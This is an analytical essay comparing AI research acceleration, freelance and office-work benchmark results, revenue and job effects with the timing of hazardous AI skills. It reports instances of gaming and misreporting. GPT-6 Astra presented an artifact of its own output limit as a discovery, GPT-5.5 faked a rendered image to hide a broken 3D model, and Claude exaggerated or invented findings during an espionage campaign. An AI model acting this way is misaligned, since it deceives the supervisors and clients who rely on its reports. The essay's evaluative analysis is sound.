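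On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall guess for the second quarter was about 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the modeling. The jump in code output from 8 to 45 times in one quarter makes the discount for low-value code more important, because nothing else suggests that research became more than five times as productive over the summer.

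### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, measured the pace of the company's progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

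The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

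Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else about 0.2 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. But METR thought causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

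The 80% figure is the hardest part to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so even the full report might not have settled the question.

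The assessment still deserves considerable weight. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't looking for evidence to support an existing belief. Anthropic's own estimates of its acceleration from AI were also moving in the same direction, from well short of a doubling in April to at least 1.5 times by September. There is good evidence that progress on well-specified tasks became faster at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about how much of this was due to AI.

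### How much AI must be helping researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Part of the progress comes from training models with more computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. The rest comes from better methods, so the discovery of those methods has to speed up by perhaps two to three times.

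Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If computing power and the researchers' own work matter equally, their work has to speed up by the square of this number, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, then adjusts for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at an uplift of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a similar uplift of 12 times.

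A formula that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a much lower figure. It makes the overall speed of research proportional to the researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55, so doubling the overall speed requires researchers to work only about 3.5 times as fast. Both calculations are reasonable, so a doubling can imply an uplift of anywhere from 3.5 to 10 times, depending on how one models research. Staff reports can't settle the matter. METR's review of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

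Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and the extrapolation relies on a single year of faster progress, part of which probably had other causes. Superintelligence within a year is worth preparing for, but the public evidence doesn't make it the most likely outcome.

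### Which parts of the work are at expert level

Models have reached or passed expert level on much of the engineering that has a clear goal and a quick automatic check, such as making a training script faster. This was true in 2024 for tasks with a two-hour limit, and METR's later results extend it to much longer tasks. Even on this kind of work, models fail about half the time when a task is as long as their 50% horizon, so someone or something has to catch the failures.

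Models do less well on the tasks researchers actually assign them. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Inference software is commercially important and largely technical, so models still struggle even with some of the engineering.

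These figures help in interpreting OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can still fail more than half of shorter tasks, as many human interns do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

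Anthropic tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on this test in the summer of 2026, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos 5 scored only 50.3%, so the models that are best at other things aren't always the best research assistants.

AI systems are still below expert level at choosing what to study, designing useful experiments and judging what results mean. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic said in April that its gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgment, and METR found the same weakness in November with its evaluation-design task.

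Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while models still had this weakness. A company that employs people with good judgment can have them direct many fast agents. AI R&D can therefore become dangerous, by speeding up the development of other hazardous capabilities, before a model can do a researcher's whole job.

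## Ordinary paid work: test results and effects on the economy

An automated test can show within minutes whether a training script runs faster, but in most paid work a client decides whether to accept the result, such as a floor plan, a report or an advertisement. Testing AI on such work requires either real projects and human judges or a shortcut, and the choice of shortcut greatly affects the test results.

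### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built the most direct test of this kind. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modeling, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace.

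The professionals also reported their prices and hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Together the projects are worth about $144,000.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project counts toward the automation rate if at least two of them decide that the client would.

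The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work they saw was bad, and judges who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on work of borderline quality. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex. However, they audited every AI deliverable that the judges had passed.

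The test leaves out work that requires talking to the client, being part of a team or doing anything physical. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An AI that scored 100% could still be worse than people at many remote jobs.

### Why the first agents failed

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so they were mostly cheaper ones.

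The judges wrote a justification for each decision, and Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 of these by the problems mentioned. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one picture to the next.

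A person would notice many of these mistakes on opening the file. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching, listening to or operating something. They did better on audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts made from code.

With so few successes, the automation rate was a poor way to compare the agents. The researchers therefore also showed judges pairs of AI deliverables and calculated Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. An agent rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

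1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Manus was rated about 100 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corresponds to beating it about 64% of the time. Newer models generally had higher ratings, so agents were improving even though nearly all of their work was still unacceptable.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The automation rate then rose quickly.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
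| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that testers had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The two figures are consistent with 35 successes out of 218 projects and 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the remaining 22.

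Part of the rise up to July came from a better testing setup. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent also inspected each deliverable as a demanding client might, and sent it back for revision. But Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 under much the same conditions, so the models must have improved as well. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because it charged more for each unit of text.)

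People charged $200 or less for half of these projects, so automating them at $150 a run wouldn't have saved much. The price has since come down. Fable 5.2 costs less than the version before it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The November scores reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) correspond to 99 successes out of 240 projects for Fable 5.2, 51 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so its lead is too large to be explained by luck. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) singles out this result as a large and important gain for a model that is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

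Fable 5.2 still failed 59% of the projects. A client using it without supervision would need a way to tell good results from bad ones, and an AI can't yet do that reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the file to see that the actual 3D model was malformed.

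### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., September 2025) gave a very different impression of AI's usefulness. Its tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, equaled or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

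GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so a model could fail nearly all of this test of paid work while matching professionals on most tasks in another.

GDPval's tasks are shorter, but that probably accounts for little of the gap. The Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken people, and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Models could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, yet they could finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they would make little sense here.

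The kind of work matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which are close to the text and code that models handle best. Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration. Many of the freelance projects require drawings, video, sound or 3D models, and an agent has to operate specialized software and inspect the results.

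GDPval's tasks also come with the relevant information already gathered. Office workers usually have to find it first, and models are much worse at that. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Models work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the requirements. Meeting every requirement is a harsher standard than GDPval's, since professionals probably wouldn't do so either, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

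The grading standards differ too. In GDPval, a model gets credit when an expert rates its work as at least as good as the human's. Judges of the freelance projects also ask whether a client would accept the result, so a project with a corrupted file or a missing scene fails no matter how good the rest is.

More recent GDPval-type results are Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on the second edition, over 100 points more than Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These ratings compare models with each other, so they can't be converted into the share of professionals that a model equals. Rankings also differ between tests. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2 on both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase in November, although Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects.

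GDPval is good evidence that models can produce many of the documents an office needs when given the right materials. But finding those materials and deciding what to produce are a large part of the jobs of the people who contributed the tasks, so GDPval is poor evidence that models can do those jobs.

### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own employees' tasks. In an early attempt in February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed all of them. One was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. The agent moved part of the text to the newsletter but had trouble with the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho gave a 10% chance that AI would manage the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance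 by the middle of 2028.

Epoch later expanded this into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

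The 65% of requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the models may have been less than 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran one pilot experiment with such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models, which could have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

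In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects that same month, so a model can be good enough for many one-off commissions but not to replace a colleague.

However, Epoch's test will always tend to make models look incapable, because Epoch removes tasks once models learn to do them. It has already dropped basic charts, since Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt and staff now partly automate that step. As a research group, Epoch may also have higher standards for charts than most employers.

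### Which kinds of work a test should include

Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of professions. In an earlier round, with more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations, all the models scored below 25%, and none completed any task in the hardest group, according to The College Fix's *Far from human level*. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%. This version has 122 tasks, and the top five models are within five tasks of each other. Its tasks differ from those in the earlier round, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much of the increase came from better models.

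*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. Its reasoning is that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on the work where they matter most. GDPx, a competing test, leaves out government and real estate and includes finance, law and chip design.

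That is a sensible way to decide which model to buy, but it can't measure broad usefulness because it omits the ordinary work that most people do. GDPx also includes cybersecurity, biology and AI research. These choices show that people who study the AI market expect some of the most valuable uses of the best models to be in the fields where misuse could do the most harm, even though few people work in them.

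### Revenue and customers

Revenue shows what customers think AI is worth paying for, whereas test results depend on what the testers choose to include. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, after growing more than fourfold during 2025. You and Bye know of hardly any technology company that kept doubling its revenue each year after passing $1 billion.

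The combined figure is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may be slowing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

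A revenue rate of $105 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world economy and just under 1% of what US employers pay in wages. It is more than three times the combined US pay of the security analysts, microbiologists and computer research scientists whose work is closest to the hazardous skills, so customers must be buying a good deal besides those skills. But the revenue is spread unevenly across kinds of work. You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused much of the growth in 2026, after crossing some threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They think growth could slow again unless models reach another threshold, such as automating office work outside programming.

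The total also doesn't show how many firms rely on AI. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) repeats a Financial Times report that 6,000 customers spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. That is very few compared with the millions of firms in the US alone, though many other firms spend less or use AI through another company's product.

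Customers also don't necessarily buy the most capable model. In July 2026, Fable 5 had the highest automation rate but accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models among companies that use the payment company Ramp. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%, although it completed only about half as many freelance projects. The cheaper model was evidently good enough for much of what these companies wanted.

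Revenue comes mostly from AI helping people do their work, while the automation rate measures work that AI completes without human help. An employee who uses a model to draft a report and then corrects it gets value from a draft that would fail Epoch's test. High revenue is therefore compatible with a low automation rate.

### The freelance market

The Remote Labor Index takes most of its projects from the freelance market, so effects on freelancers are also relevant. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the types of work most exposed to language models.

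The study also measured how well freelancers' education, experience and ratings predicted whom clients would hire. In the exposed categories, their predictive power fell by about 7.8%, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. Clients seem to care less about who does such work and more about its price, presumably because AI has made the results more alike.

The number of new postings fell much more. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%.

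A general decline of 19% makes it harder to blame AI for all of the fall in any one category. Clients may also have moved to other platforms or cut their spending for unrelated reasons. The 7% estimate deserves more weight as a measure of AI's effect because it focuses on the most exposed work and covers years before and after ChatGPT's release. Still, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less.

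Most projects in the Remote Labor Index would fall under that limit. Yet throughout 2025, the best agents could complete only a few percent of them to a professional's standard. If AI did reduce demand for freelancers that year, it mostly wasn't by matching their work unaided. Clients may instead have done small jobs themselves with a chatbot's help, or accepted slightly worse work that cost almost nothing. An automation rate doesn't count either of these, so AI can affect a market well before it scores highly.

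AI has also created some freelance work. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, according to Huxiu, although average income per contract fell by 13%. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work than other projects. Both findings may be true, since income per AI contract could have fallen and still be higher than for other projects.

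### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programming is probably the occupation in which AI has gone furthest, and two 2026 studies measured what programmers produce with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later had to undo didn't rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously careless. But developers under orders to double a number can split the same work into smaller pieces, and, as the study's title suggests, people have to review all the changes.

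Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't increase to match.

We would expect a gap like this if writing code is only one part of making software. In the simple formula that Kwa used for Anthropic's researchers, 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases imply that coding was about a quarter of the work. This estimate is rough because the 180% increase in code is the top of the measured range. A 30% increase in releases is still large compared with the gains from most new tools. However, if people don't download the additional software, it may be worth less than what developers were already releasing.

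Measures of code therefore overstate economic usefulness, just as they overstate the speed-up of AI research. Revenue can also overstate usefulness for a while, because firms pay for the models when programmers use them, whether or not the code ends up in a product anyone wants.

### Jobs

If AI could do a large share of ordinary work, its effects should eventually appear in employment data. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The total equals 0.13% of US jobs and averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction related to data centers employs 319,000 more people than it would have on the earlier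 trend.

Layoff announcements can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Announcements also leave out jobs lost when companies stop replacing people who leave.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to count those missing jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, they found that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to about 1% of all US jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made and name AI only as a possible cause.

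Roughly half of the gap is growth that the old trend predicted but that didn't happen, so the gap's size depends on whether that trend would have continued without AI. The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when models could do little office work without constant supervision. Heavy hiring during the pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates could also have contributed. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2026 than in 2023, but the total doesn't show how much of the gap arose in each year.

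The employment evidence is consistent with anything from almost no effect to the loss of about 1% of jobs. Even a 1% loss would mean that AI hasn't taken over a large share of ordinary work, although job losses may understate what models can do because adoption is slow.

### How far and how fast

How close AI has come to broad economic usefulness depends on the kind of work. On self-contained office tasks, the best models reached an acceptable standard around the end of 2025. On complete freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored fairly close to 50% in November 2026, and no other model in the published comparison scored much above 20%. Models still fell short of what an employer would accept when the work included finding information and judging what was worth doing, as it does at Epoch.

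The freelance results are improving fastest. Hinchcliffe puts the historical doubling time of the best automation rate at about three months and warns against projecting it far ahead. The rate can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. It is fairer to extrapolate the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the automation rate. These odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in just over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that pace, the automation rate would reach 90% in late summer 2027.

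That date is a guess based on a trend whose starting point is unreliable, because the first score rests on six projects and the testing setup later improved. The remaining projects may also be harder than those already completed. But even at half the rate of progress, the best model would pass 50% in early 2027. AI failed the vast majority of ordinary projects in October 2025, but within a few months it may no longer fail most of them.

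Effects on the economy are smaller and harder to extrapolate. Customers were paying about three and a half times as much for the two leading companies' models in August 2026 as in January, but researchers can measure only roughly 30% more output, even in programming.

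## Whether the hazardous skills came first, and why

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, still under half, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects. Models had outscored the median virologist at troubleshooting experiments two years and nine months earlier. The order is less clear for hacking, and it reverses if usefulness is measured by GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, instead of the Remote Labor Index.

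### The dates

Where possible, the table uses roughly the same bar for hazardous skills and paid work. The model must either outscore the median expert or produce work that judges rate at least as good as a professional's more than half the time. Dates are when the model was released, except for the AI research tasks and the first freelance result, where they are when the researchers published.

| Date | Hazardous skills | Paid work |
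| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro outscores the median virologist | |
| November 2024 | Agents outscore experts on AI research tasks with a two-hour limit | |
| October 2025 | | Best agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 equals or beats professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview succeeds in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks | |
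| November 2026 | | Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of freelance projects |
| Not yet shown | Novices do significantly better in the laboratory with a model's help | A model meets Epoch's standard for an employee |

The hacking date is the shakiest, because AISI's tasks have no human scores.

The GDPval date is more certain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model beat the professionals on 49.8% of tasks and lost on 29.1%, so it comes out ahead however one counts the ties. GPT-5, released four months earlier, had equaled or beaten them on only 38.8%. The professionals were also a strong comparison group. They had 14 years of experience on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025), more than twice as much as the virologists.

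Subtracting the dates gives each hazardous skill's lead over paid work, in months.

| Hazardous skill | Lead over GDPval | Lead over half of the freelance projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22 | More than 33 |
| AI research tasks (two-hour limit) | 13 | More than 24 |
| Expert-level hacking tasks | −4 | More than 7 |

The figures on the right are minimums because no model had completed half of the freelance projects by November 2026. Measuring paid work with GDPval instead reduces every lead by at least 11 months, and hacking then comes after paid work.

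Virology's lead over GDPval shrinks to 8 months if it is counted from April 2025, when SecureBio's test first showed how good the models were. The lead disappears if a model has to beat every virologist, because that didn't happen until early 2026, after GPT-5.2's GDPval result. Virology still comes before the freelance projects under all of these changes.

Neither test of paid work fully measures broad usefulness. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Broad usefulness would then come later than either date, and the leads in the table would be too short. The results at Epoch also suggest this, since none of the six models in Hong's November test met the standard for an employee.

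A bigger problem with virology's early date is that it comes from a written test, and models also did well early on written tests in harmless fields. GPT-4, released in March 2023, 11 months before Gemini 1.5 Pro, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite that score in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and argue that it is very weak evidence of whether AI can practice law.

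Much of biology's lead probably comes from measuring the hazard with questions and the paid work with finished products. On exams, models did well in law before virology. In practical work, they were producing acceptable office documents by the end of 2025, while the randomized laboratory trial had found no significant benefit for novices using that year's models.

### Harm so far, and use so far

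Comparing actual harms with actual economic use gives a different order. Two cases stand out in the public record of serious harm involving AI.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, a figure outsiders couldn't check. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down.

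The other case is much larger, but AI's role in it is in dispute. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months and had exploited an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the rest needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is evidence that companies take on risk when they adopt AI, but it is little evidence of how well models can hack.

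Economic use was well under way before either case. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. US employers pay $10.85 trillion in wages, so that gain is worth roughly $14 billion to $95 billion a year. Even the low figure is more than twice the Binance loss. By August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $105 billion a year.

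So if "precede" refers to effects in the world, economic use came first, by about a year. But the effects so far, a few percent of working hours and an espionage campaign, fall far short of the outcomes people argue about, which are AI doing a large share of ordinary work and AI causing a catastrophe.

The record of harm is also less complete than the record of revenue, because companies publish their sales while spies hide what they do and victims often have reasons to keep quiet. And the absence of a rare event is weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be an 81% chance of two years passing without one.

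AI research may be an exception to this order. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. This speedup is a real effect, and it came before AI had taken over a large share of work anywhere else. Cotra considers the finding the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. But faster research isn't itself a harm, and Anthropic profits from it, so the finding is also evidence of usefulness.

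### Training on tasks that a computer can check

One proposed cause of the order in the test results is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as hacking puzzles. It is less suited to tasks like drawing a floor plan, where a client has to judge the result.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the trend for earlier models. All three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

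The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It also tests programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of setup. But it had only about a year of data from before the change, so Epoch could have missed a moderate speed-up.

Ease of checking is a good explanation of why hacking and research engineering improved faster than design work. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. But ease of checking doesn't explain why dangerous skills would come before useful ones, because ordinary programming is just as easy to check as hacking. AISI estimates that the two are improving at almost the same pace.

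That explanation also doesn't account for virology, where Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist before the first reasoning models existed. The answers to those test questions depend on agreement among a few specialists. A simpler explanation is that models learn from an enormous amount of text, which helps them on written tests in virology as in law.

### One success or steady reliability

Another proposed cause is that an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while an employer needs nearly every result to be good. If each of n tries succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

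1 − (1 − p)^n

A 30% chance on each try becomes 97% over ten tries. Now suppose a job has k steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability q. The chance of completing the job is

q^k

If a job has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time, its chance of completing the whole job is 36%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a success rate of 99.7% on each step. A model could therefore pose a serious threat while still being too unreliable to do an employee's work well.

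Attacks also have many steps, so both formulas apply to them. A full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a single attempt would succeed 19% of the time, but ten attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one complete attack.

These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. A model that fails at something once will often fail at it again for the same reason. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, so retrying could not have raised its success rate on those tasks above about two thirds. In the most extreme case, a 30% success rate means that the model always breaks into 30% of targets and never into the other 70%, so ten tries at one target would achieve no more than one try.

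The real chance of success after ten tries at a single target is thus between 30% and 97%. An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can get closer to 97% by trying ten different ones, unless they all have the same defenses. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI's test ranges had no defenders, so its results don't include this effect. In biology, each try can take weeks of laboratory work.

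The steps of a job aren't independent. A worker who notices a mistake can go back and fix it, while misreading the brief at the start can spoil everything that follows. If the freelance projects had failed because small, independent errors piled up, longer projects should have failed more often. With a 95% chance of success at each step, going from 10 steps to 20 cuts the chance of completing the job from 60% to 36%. But the Center for AI Safety found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents seem to have failed mostly because they couldn't do certain kinds of work at all.

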